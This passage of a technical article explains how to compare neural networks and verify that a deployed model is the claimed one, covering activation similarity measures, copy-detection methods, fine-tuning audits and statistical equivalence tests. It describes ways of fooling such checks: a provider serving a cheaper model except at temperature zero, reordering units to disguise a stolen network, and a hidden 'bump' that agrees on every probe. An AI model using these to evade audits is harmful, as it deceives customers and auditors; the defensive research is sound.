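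Token-DiFR also had trouble with some honest variation. For one Qwen model, switching software produced gaps about as large as storing the working data in 8 bits did. When the verifier allowed for differences between GPU types, the basic score no longer reliably detected that this model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

Both methods require the model's weights. A customer without the seed can still use Token-DiFR by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. But a dishonest company could run the real model only for requests at temperature zero and use a cheaper one for all others.

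## Summarising hidden activations

Hidden activations can reveal a change in a network sooner than its outputs do, as the results for Activation-DiFR showed. That comparison was simple because both sides were meant to be running the same model, so every hidden unit had a counterpart. Separately trained networks don't have this pairing, so many of the obvious comparisons can't be used on them.

### Statistics of units and layers

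The simplest statistics describe one unit at a time. If a₁, …, a_N are a unit's activations on N probes, then

mean: m = (1/N) · Σᵢ aᵢ

variance: v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − m)²

activation frequency = (number of probes with aᵢ > 0) / N

A ReLU unit with an activation frequency of 0 contributed nothing to the output on any probe. A unit with a frequency of 1 was active on every probe, so it passed on its pre-activation value unchanged.

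The covariance of two units measures whether their activations rise and fall together. For units j and k it is

C_jk = (1/N) · Σᵢ (a_ij − m_j)(a_ik − m_k)

where a_ij is the activation of unit j on probe i. A layer with p units has a covariance table with p rows and p columns.

A representational similarity matrix compares pairs of probes instead of pairs of units. Its entry for probes i and j is

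K_ij = Σ_u a_iu · a_ju

with the sum running over all units u in the layer. The entry is large if the layer responds strongly and in the same way to both probes. Neuroscientists use such tables to compare brain areas, individuals and species, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The table always has N rows and N columns, so it allows comparisons between layers of different widths.

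### What pooling loses

The table shows three imaginary units and their responses to four photos.

| Probe | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog outdoors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Activation frequency | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Unit A responds to dogs, B to cats and C to indoor scenes. A and B have opposite values on every probe, and A and C are uncorrelated. Yet each unit is at 0 on two probes and at 1 on the other two, so all three have the same histogram, mean, variance and activation frequency. More statistics of this kind would not distinguish the units, because none depends on which probe produced which value.

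Covariance retains a little more information, because it distinguishes a layer made of A and B, whose units have a covariance of −0.25, from a layer made of two copies of A, whose units have a covariance of +0.25. But reordering the rows of the response matrix leaves the covariance table unchanged, so it also doesn't show which photos the units responded to.

The representational similarity matrix has a separate entry for each pair of probes. After we subtract each unit's mean, the matrix for a layer containing only A has an entry of 0.25 for two photos of the same kind of animal and −0.25 for a cat and a dog. The matrix for a layer containing only C has 0.25 for two photos in the same setting and −0.25 otherwise.

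A layer containing only B has the same table as one containing only A. Treating the two layers as the same is reasonable for many purposes, because B is always 1 − A, so the next layer can get the same total from B as from A by reversing the sign of one weight and adjusting its bias.

### Reordering and rescaling units

Unit statistics have another problem when the networks were trained separately. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its output.

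The first is to reorder the units of a hidden layer, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so it makes no sense to compare the means of two units just because they are in the same position.

The second is to rescale a unit. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z)

so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 multiplies its activation by 5, and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 cancels the effect. Applied to the first unit of the network f in the worked example, this gives

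f(x) = (1/5) · ReLU(5x) − ReLU(−x)

which still equals x for every x. Over the five probes, the unit's mean activation rises from 0.6 to 3 and its variance from 0.64 to 16. Only its activation frequency stays the same, at 40%.

Sorting the units by their means does not solve the ordering problem because, as Kutomanov points out, the resulting order is unstable. If two units have nearly equal means, a tiny change in the weights can swap their positions. Sorting also does not remove differences in scale.

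A statistic for comparing separately trained ReLU networks should therefore stay the same after reordering the units or multiplying each one by its own positive factor. It should also depend on which probes produced which responses. The most widely used measures only partly meet these requirements.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two representational similarity matrices are. In its simplest form, linear CKA, the calculation has three steps.

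1. Give both networks the same probes, record one layer of each, and subtract every unit's mean.
2. Compute the representational similarity matrices K and L of the two layers.
3. Treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the lists:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_ij · L_ij / √( Σᵢⱼ K_ij² · Σᵢⱼ L_ij² )

CKA lies between 0 and 1. For layers with one unit each, CKA is 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

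The order of the units doesn't affect CKA, because each entry of K is a sum over all units. Multiplying the whole layer by c multiplies every entry by c², which cancels in the division. Rotating the activations replaces each unit with a weighted sum of the original units, but leaves CKA unchanged because rotation preserves the dot products in K.

Rescaling a single unit changes CKA. Suppose a layer consists of units A and C, and someone multiplies A's activation by 5 and divides its outgoing weights by 5. The old and new networks have the same output on every input, but the CKA between their layers is only 0.73.

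Kornblith and colleagues accept this on purpose. They found that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large-scale patterns of variation, so the relative size of activations carries useful information. This argument applies to networks as training usually produces them, and someone could still distort the measure by deliberately rescaling units.

CKA can also vary because of superposition, which is a less artificial cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. In simulations for *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), similarity scores varied with how tightly the features were compressed, even when both systems represented exactly the same features.

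### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Farmahinifarahani and Lopes applied to outputs, also works on hidden layers. The first correlation it finds is

ρ₁ = max over w and z of corr(Xw, Yz)

where X and Y are the two response matrices after subtracting the means, and w and z are the weights used to combine each layer's units. It then finds a second pair of combinations, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of units in the narrower layer. The final score is usually the average of the correlations or of their squares.

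CCA allows any weights, so rescaling a unit doesn't change the score. The two layers that had a CKA of 0.73 get a perfect CCA score. More generally, the score stays the same under any invertible linear change, meaning any mixing of the units that another mixing could undo.

This flexibility becomes a serious problem in wide layers. Once each unit's mean response is subtracted, weighted sums of three independent units can exactly reproduce any pattern of responses to four probes, so CCA would find perfect correlations even between unrelated layers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with the same flexibility cannot distinguish layers that have at least as many independent units as there are probes. Some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the training set.

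A measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single units must also ignore every other invertible linear change, because combining rotations with such rescalings produces all of them. To avoid the weaknesses of CCA, a measure has to be sensitive to at least one of the two.

### Matching units by when they are active

Kutomanov takes the option of giving up rotations. The method records only which probes switch a unit on, which doesn't depend on the unit's scale. It then measures how different two units are by their Jaccard distance:

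distance = 1 − (probes that activate both units) / (probes that activate at least one)

Only one of the four photos activates both A and C, while three activate at least one of them, so their distance is 2/3. No photo activates both A and B, so their distance is 1, although they are identical under CKA. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the units of the two layers to minimise the total distance, so the order in which the units are listed doesn't matter. The average distance between paired units is the score for the layer.

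Kutomanov tried this on two networks with 32 hidden units each, trained to decide whether a point in a plane lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. Over 16,000 probe points, the average distance was 0.156, or 0.170 with a faster approximation. Half of the 32 pairs had distances below 0.1, but two had distances above 0.8.

Kutomanov interprets this as fairly high similarity, but the experiment had no unrelated networks for comparison, and some of the similarity may be due to chance. Each hidden unit in these networks is active on one side of a straight line. Two lines that cross at 10 degrees in the centre of a disc can give a Jaccard distance of only 0.11, and a close match is often easy to find among 32 lines. The method also ignores how strongly an active unit responds.

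### Testing the measures against known differences

None of these measures is obviously right, so researchers have tested them on networks whose relationship they already know. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random weights. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time when they measured similarity with CKA, but only 1.4% to 15.1% of the time with variants of CCA.

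The gap was much smaller for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Every measure did reasonably well on them, and one version of CCA did slightly better than most.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, set a broader standard. They wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and to ignore those that don't. They compared three measures:

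- CKA
- projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to combinations that account for more of the activations
- the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap

The first comparison was between copies of the language model BERT trained from different random seeds. Projection-weighted CCA did badly, rating the seventh layers of two copies as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same copy. CKA did much better, and Procrustes was in between.

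In the second test, Ding and colleagues took one layer and deleted its principal components, the independent directions in which its activations vary, starting with the smallest. They noted when the damaged layer was first further from the original, by each measure, than a copy trained from another seed. They also trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using what was left of the layer. With BERT's last layer intact, the classifier's accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

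| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage because it depends heavily on the largest activations. Each entry of K contains a product of two activations, and CKA multiplies the entries together, so a direction with activations ten times as large counts 10,000 times as much. If unit A's activations were ten times as large as C's, the CKA between the layer before and after deleting C would be 0.99995, even though the deletion would remove all the information about whether a photo was taken indoors.

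CCA has nearly the opposite weakness. It can give a lot of weight to small, random variations that differ between training runs.

Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives some of their rank correlations for language models.

| What varied between the networks | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
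|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and training seed | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences designed to mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, though rarely the best. The third row is the most encouraging for anyone who relies on a fixed probe set, because distances computed from ordinary sentences still gave some indication of how differently the networks would handle misleading ones. In the last two rows, all three measures failed to detect most of the differences in accuracy.

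### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, reached a similar conclusion. It tested more measures, 24 in all, on 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

Two of their six tests checked whether a measure could predict differences in accuracy or in individual outputs between networks that differed only in their training seed. Three others used groups of networks deliberately trained in different ways, some on partly random labels, some on data containing a clue that revealed the answer, and some on altered copies of the inputs. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checked whether nearby layers of a network scored as more similar than distant ones.

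No measure did best everywhere. The table ranks some of them by median performance, where 1 is best and 24 is worst.

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Difference in magnitude | 23 | 22 | 21 |
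| Difference in concentricity | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Difference in uniformity | 21 | 24 | 24 |

Distance correlation resembles CKA but starts from the distances between probes. It performs surprisingly well for a measure that few people use. The last three rows cover measures that compare descriptive statistics of whole layers, such as how evenly the activations spread out. These mostly perform poorly, as one would expect, because they discard the link between probes and responses.

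Pooled statistics can still be useful for a particular question. Concentricity describes how closely activations cluster around their average direction. It scored 0.96 at identifying how many random labels a BERT model had learned from, compared with 0.59 for CKA, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the groups.

Even good measures of similarity between hidden activations were only loosely related to similarity between outputs. In Klabunde and colleagues' detailed results for one network of each kind, the correlation between CKA and output similarity (measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence) was 0.58 for graphs, 0.48 for language and 0.30 for images. A high CKA score is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the outputs directly.

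### DeepJudge: detecting copied networks

Much of this difficulty disappears if one network began as a copy of the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only moderately, so each unit in the copy still corresponds to the same unit in the original. One can then subtract their activations on each probe.

DeepJudge, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Copy, Right?*, uses this to detect stolen networks. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations of corresponding units on probe i, the unit output distance is

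(1/N) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Units A and B have identical means but would have a distance of 1. The layer output distance is the length of the difference between the two layers' activation vectors, averaged over the probes. DeepJudge also has a version of each distance that compares only whether units are on or off.

DeepJudge makes its probes specifically for the original network. For each unit, it starts with an ordinary input and adjusts that input step by step until the unit's activation exceeds a threshold based on the highest value seen in training. Such extreme responses are more distinctive than responses to typical inputs.

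The table shows average results for networks that classify small photos. "Pruned" means the thief removed the smallest weights and then fine-tuned the rest. The results in the output column come from different probes, which are images altered so that the original network misclassifies them.

| Network compared with the original | Unit output distance | Layer output distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence of outputs |
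|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, last layer fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Copy, last layer reset and all layers retrained | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Copy, 20% pruned | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Copy, 60% pruned | 0.62 | 2.80 | 0.23 |
| Independent, same training data | 3.09 | 11.85 | 0.60 |
| Independent, different training data | 3.21 | 12.60 | 0.62 |

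The hidden layers must have zeros in the first row because fine-tuning only the last layer doesn't change them. In the other rows, the gap between copies and independent networks is wider for hidden activations than for outputs. Chen and colleagues found the same clear separation on handwritten digits, larger photos and spoken commands.

Independent networks have large unit distances partly because their units are in a different order, so a large distance doesn't show that two networks work differently. A small distance is still strong evidence of a shared origin.

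A thief can easily disguise a stolen network by reordering its hidden units. This changes which unit responds to which probe, takes almost no computation and leaves the output intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a thief could hardly change the on/off pattern of all the hidden units without retraining the network completely, but reordering changes that pattern without any retraining. An investigator would have to match the units before comparing the networks, for example by correlating their activations.

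A thief can also train a new network from scratch on the original's answers, in which case there is no reason to expect its units to correspond to the original's. Chen and colleagues used only outputs in these cases. They identified the copies made by two methods of this kind but missed those made by a third, which were far less accurate than the originals.

### The Activation Difference Lens

When two networks share an origin, even a plain average can be very informative, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They used their Activation Difference Lens to try to infer what a language model was fine-tuned on, without access to the training data.

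1. Take 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of each, and record the activations of the middle layer.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference over all texts. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each vector into words. One way is to insert it into a model's activations and note which tokens the model then predicts. Another, known as steering, is to add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes.

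The average difference equals the difference between the two models' mean activations, so it is a pooled statistic. Pooling helps here because changes that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out, leaving whatever shift fine-tuning added to every text.

The results can directly reflect what a model learned. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The most likely tokens from its difference vector included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model while it wrote a joke about a barista, the joke included a "cozy cat coffee".

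Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models, fine-tuned from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as the wrong temperature for baking a cake. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six on a game in which they had to hide a secret word. The last was the model with a preference for cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. In some conditions, it could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models.

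| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject | Got most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Difference vectors only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no difference vectors | 39% | 1% |

This probably worked because all the fine-tuning texts were about the same subject, so a constant shift towards that subject made them easier to predict. To check, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the corresponding part from the original model. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning texts and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

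Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the signal considerably. The effect was already clear with 4,000 ordinary texts added to 40,000 fine-tuning texts. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was no higher than the level for identifying the broad subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 ordinary texts was enough to remove the signal, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much milder in the other two models in the experiment.

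When Minder and colleagues applied the method to models given ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found few or no traces. The method may therefore work much less well on models that companies train for general use.

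## Deciding how similar is similar enough

A similarity score, such as the 0.86 in Mutlu's experiment, means little without a scale. Researchers can build one by computing the same score for pairs of networks whose relation is already known. Sampling error also matters, because a different set of inputs would have given a somewhat different score.

### Building a scale from reference pairs

Even two runs of the same network may not match perfectly, because rounding can differ between runs. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured this for Laya, a text model that chooses between named options. They reran it with different batch sizes and input orders, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. Any change in a compressed copy's decisions is therefore probably due to the compression.

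The table shows how often compressed copies made a different decision from the original, first on synthetic questions like those Laya was trained on, then on questions from public benchmarks.

| Compressed copy | Changed decisions, familiar questions | Changed decisions, public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights (bf16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Top six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |
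| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |

The scale depends on the probes. Deleting six layers looks milder than 6-bit rounding on familiar questions but worse on the benchmarks. Laya is close to guessing on the benchmark questions, which probably makes its answers there easier to change.

A network retrained from another random seed is usually further away. Mutlu's matched digit classifiers disagreed on about 3% of test images. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement between repeated training runs on standard photo datasets, and not only on images that the networks misclassified. The amount of disagreement also depends on the training method. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), networks that used a running average of their weights disagreed less from run to run. The reference network should therefore be trained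 the same way as the networks being compared.

A network trained for another task provides a reference point for low similarity. If its labels are unrelated to the first network's, and the first network uses ten labels equally often, the two will disagree on 90% of probes. This baseline is easy to beat, since any two competent networks for the same task will disagree less often. If the tasks have different labels, comparing the networks requires a score like ModelDiff's.

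Reference pairs are best compared on the same probes as the pair in question. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), one disagreement rate varied by up to 5.6 percentage points depending on how the data was split into training and test examples. Differences between two methods on the same split varied by at most 3.9 points.

### NFARD: closer than independent networks

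The survey *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) divides methods for recognising copied classifiers into queries, representation and calibration. Calibration turns a distance into a decision, and reference pairs are a natural way to do it. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced NFARD in *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection*. It tests whether a suspect network is closer to the original than independently trained networks are, and it can be used when only output probabilities are available.

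1. From the original's training data, take the 1,000 inputs on which its output probabilities have the highest entropy.
2. Give them to the original, the suspect and five reference networks. The references have the original's architecture and task, but someone trained them independently.
3. For each class, list the logarithms of the probabilities that a network gives to that class across all the probes. Calculate the Euclidean distance between the original's list and each other network's list, and average over the classes.
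4. Find the median M of the six distances and their interquartile range IQR, which is the width of the middle half of the values. The threshold is M − 0.85 · IQR.
5. Subtract the suspect's distance from the threshold. Repeat the calculation with cosine distances, multiply that result by 120 because cosine distances are so small, and add the two. A positive total means that the suspect probably derives from the original.

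Suppose the references are at Euclidean distances of 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78, and the suspect is at 30. The median of all six distances is 68 and the interquartile range is 10, so the threshold is 59.5 and the suspect is 29.5 below it. If the suspect were at 69 instead, the threshold would be about 64 and the suspect would be above it.

Luan and colleagues tested NFARD on image classifiers with four architectures and three datasets. The average distances they reported form a scale of the kind described above.

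| Network compared with the original | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| 16-bit copy | 0.11 |
| 8-bit copy | 1.1 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 3.5 |
| 30% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 21.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 29.6 |
| Last layer reset, all layers retrained | 38.3 |
| Independently trained | 69.0 |

Using only outputs, NFARD identified 122 of 126 derived networks and wrongly flagged none of 60 independent ones. With access to hidden layers, it identified all 126. The logarithms in step 3 help because they magnify differences between small probabilities. Without them, NFARD missed 13 derived networks and wrongly flagged 4 independent ones. ModelDiff identified 117 derived networks but also flagged 28 of the 60 independent ones, so its threshold was far too lenient for this test.

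The results depend heavily on choosing suitable reference networks. On an older benchmark, NFARD recognised 73 of 84 derived networks and wrongly flagged 3 of 28 others. Luan and colleagues point out that the reference networks in that benchmark were much less accurate than the originals (55% against 80% in one example). Less accurate references tend to be further from the original, which makes an independent network look suspiciously close by comparison.

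Five references are also rather few. If an independent suspect comes from the same population as the references, it will be the closest of the six about one time in six. At least 19 references are needed before being closest is significant at the 5% level. NFARD also requires a clear gap, which is stronger evidence, but five distances give only a rough idea of how much independent networks vary.

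When a suspect network has a different architecture or task, NFARD first finds the weighted sums of one network's columns that best fit the other's. As with CCA in wide layers, this fit means little unless there are far more probes than columns to combine.

Similar methods exist for language models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a suspect model's similarity to the original with that of unrelated control models, preferably ones for the same language and purpose. No clear similarity threshold separates related from unrelated models, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether some candidates are unusually close to the target compared with the rest.

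NFARD tests whether one network was derived from another. It can correctly identify a heavily retrained copy even when many of the copy's answers differ from the original's, so a positive result doesn't show that the two networks are interchangeable.

### What randomly drawn probes guarantee

Statistics can give firmer guarantees about interchangeability, provided that the probes are independent draws from the input distribution. The simplest case is two networks that agree on every probe. If their true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement on n probes is

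(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

This is at most 5% when p is at least ln(20)/n. So after n probes without a disagreement, one can state with 95% confidence that

p < ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 probes, the limit is about 0.1%, which still allows up to a million disagreements in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million probes, all without a disagreement. The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if the true rate were above the limit, a test with no disagreements would occur less than 5% of the time.

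A few disagreements raise the limit only moderately. One disagreement in 3,000 probes gives a limit of about 0.16%, and five give about 0.35%. NFARD raised no false alarms in 60 tests, but by the same reasoning its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%, if those tests count as independent draws.

Hoeffding's inequality covers other averages, as long as each probe's score is between 0 and 1. If S is the average over n independent probes and μ is the true average over the input distribution, then

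P( |S − μ| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nt²)

With 600 probes, the chance of an error of 0.05 or more is at most 2 · e^(−3), or about 10%. Being 95% sure of an error below 0.01 requires about 18,400 probes. This bound applies to the disagreement rate and to Jensen–Shannon divergence divided by ln 2, but not to KL divergence, which has no upper limit.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes almost nothing about how the scores vary, so its limits are often very loose. For 3,000 probes with no disagreement, its one-sided version gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the disagreement rate, instead of 0.1%.

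### What breaks these guarantees

Choosing probes after seeing the results is the most obvious way to invalidate the statistical guarantees. Suppose two networks disagree on 0.3% of inputs. A set of 1,000 random probes will show no disagreement about 5% of the time. Someone who tries twenty such sets has a 64% chance of finding at least one with no disagreements, and could report only that one. Removing a few probes on which the networks disagree, on the grounds that they are "unrepresentative", also hides the disagreement. The guarantees also don't apply to probes selected for being informative, like those of *DISCO* or NFARD, because these aren't random draws from the input distribution.

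Near-duplicates make a probe set look larger than it is. If 3,000 probes consist of ten slightly edited versions of each of 300 photos, the networks may well treat all ten versions of a photo alike. Even if the networks agree on every probe, the upper limit on their disagreement rate is then closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

Comparing many pairs causes a similar problem to trying many probe sets, since some pairs will by luck look closer than they are. To correct for this with M pairs, we can replace ln(20)/n with ln(20M)/n, which gives limits that all hold at once with 95% confidence, even if every pair receives the same probes. Bruckner's 165 language models form 13,530 pairs, which raises the limit for a clean pair only from about 3/n to 12.5/n.

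This kind of correction does not help if people use the networks on inputs from a different distribution than the test inputs. For example, testing Laya's compressed copies on any number of familiar questions would not have shown how often their answers change on public benchmarks.

### Confidence intervals for error consistency

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't directly cover error consistency, because kappa is a ratio and not an average over probes. Geirhos and colleagues simulated their confidence intervals because Cohen's original interval formula had turned out to be wrong. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing N probes with replacement from the original N, keeping both networks' answers to each probe together, and recalculating kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values form the confidence interval.

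For the two classifiers with 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.44 on 1,000 probes, a standard approximation gives an interval for kappa of about 0.35 to 0.54. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, intervals at 400 probes were still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in earlier work.

In a reanalysis of a comparison of 52 vision models with people, every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The average Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The ranking by error consistency was less certain on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain, where any of the top ten models could have been second.

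Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 probes per classifier, and classifiers with an accuracy of about 75%, and no higher than 90%. When a network is nearly perfect, some bootstrap samples contain none of its mistakes. Kappa is zero for those samples, which lowers the estimates.

Bootstrapping also fails when the observed disagreement rate is zero. If no probe shows a disagreement, no resample will either, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The ln(20)/n limit is appropriate in that case.

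### Showing equivalence

A test that finds no significant difference between two networks does not show that they are equivalent. Two networks that agree on 20 probes could still disagree on up to 14% of inputs. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test rarely detected 8-bit quantisation, so passing either test doesn't rule it out.

With enough probes, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has over eleven thousand paired trials, so it reports the smallest margin that the data show the effect falls within. Readers can then judge whether that margin is small enough for their purposes.

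An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the networks differ by at least some margin, and we conclude that they are equivalent only if the data make this implausible.

1. Specify the input distribution and the largest disagreement rate that would be acceptable. This is the margin.
2. Fix the number of probes and work out how many disagreements to allow.
3. Draw fresh probes at random and run both networks on them.
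4. Declare equivalence if the number of disagreements is within the limit.

Suppose the margin is 1%, and networks with a true disagreement rate of 1% or more should pass at most 5% of the time. With 300 probes, networks can then pass only if they never disagree, so those with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. With 3,000 probes, up to 20 disagreements are acceptable, and networks with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time.

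The margin has to rest on something other than statistics, such as how much harm a changed answer would do, or how much two networks already accepted as interchangeable differ. If a company regularly retrains its network and its customers accept that 3% of answers change each time, 3% may be a reasonable margin for a compressed copy. Fixing the margin in advance matters because almost any pair of networks can pass if someone widens the margin after seeing the result.

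### Equal accuracy is a weaker claim

Engineers often claim that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims of equivalence. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with the individual answers readers would need to check the claim.

A difference in accuracy can be positive or negative, so the usual method is two one-sided tests. For a margin m, one tests whether the difference is above −m and the other whether it is below +m. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

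If both models answer the same questions and are in truth equally accurate, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = p_d · (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

where p_d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, the median p_d was 12%, so a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 2,570 questions. Singh's own figure is 1,855, because the formula there has 0.842 in place of 1.282. That value gives equally accurate models only a 60% chance of passing, since the estimate can miss the margin on either side. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive the version with the larger value.

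Passing this test doesn't show that the models give similar answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compression can leave accuracy almost unchanged while many answers flip from right to wrong and about as many flip from wrong to right. In one of Singh's examples, two 4-bit versions of a Qwen model had accuracies of 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 maths problems, but exactly one of them was right on 17.7% of the problems. Of the 145 comparisons in Singh's collection with identical accuracies, 128 differed in which questions were answered correctly. Someone who wants to replace one model with another should therefore set a margin for the disagreement rate as well.

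### When the claim is about a training method

A claim about two training methods, rather than two particular networks, needs more training runs, not just more probes. Each run counts as a single observation, because another random seed could have produced a better or worse network. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of how well networks distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images, with two runs per method. The methods' average scores differed by 0.006, within the margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval for the difference extended beyond that margin, from −0.032 to 0.043, and a simulation suggested that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

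The number of runs needed varies greatly by task. Knopov and Shvai calculate that, for a margin of one percentage point in accuracy, one language task would need 5 runs per method, while another would need 636 because its results depend so much on the seed.

They also studied 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The worst was 8 percentage points less accurate than the median. A random sample of ten copies has about a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%, and for five copies, the number of references NFARD uses, the chance is 77%. A scale based on a handful of retrained networks can therefore easily understate how much retraining changes a network.

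## What a finite probe set can miss

If two networks agree on many randomly chosen probes, they probably disagree on few other inputs, but they may differ by a large amount on those few. Choosing the probes more carefully can't fully solve this problem, because networks that agree on every probe in a finite set can still differ greatly elsewhere.

### A bump between the probes

For any finite probe set and any ReLU network f, there is another ReLU network with the same outputs on every probe and different outputs elsewhere. One can build it in four steps.

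1. Pick any input a that is not a probe.
2. Measure its distance from each probe by adding up the differences in all d coordinates, and let w be the smallest of these distances.
3. Define the bump b(x) = ReLU(w − Σᵢ |xᵢ − aᵢ|).
4. Add a multiple of it to the original network: f(x) + c · b(x), where c is any number except zero.

Every probe is at least w away from a, so the bump is zero at every probe and the outputs match there. At a, the bump equals w, so the outputs differ by c · w, which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing c.

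The result is still a ReLU network because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Two units per coordinate compute the distance from a, and one more unit computes the bump. For an image of 784 pixels, this takes 1,569 extra units, which run alongside the original network until the output layer adds the results.

In the worked example, f(x) = x and the probes are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With a = 0.5, w = 0.5 and c = 1,000, the altered network matches f on all five probes but returns 500.5 at x = 0.5. A new probe at 0.5 would expose this bump, but a narrower one could still fit between 0 and 0.5.

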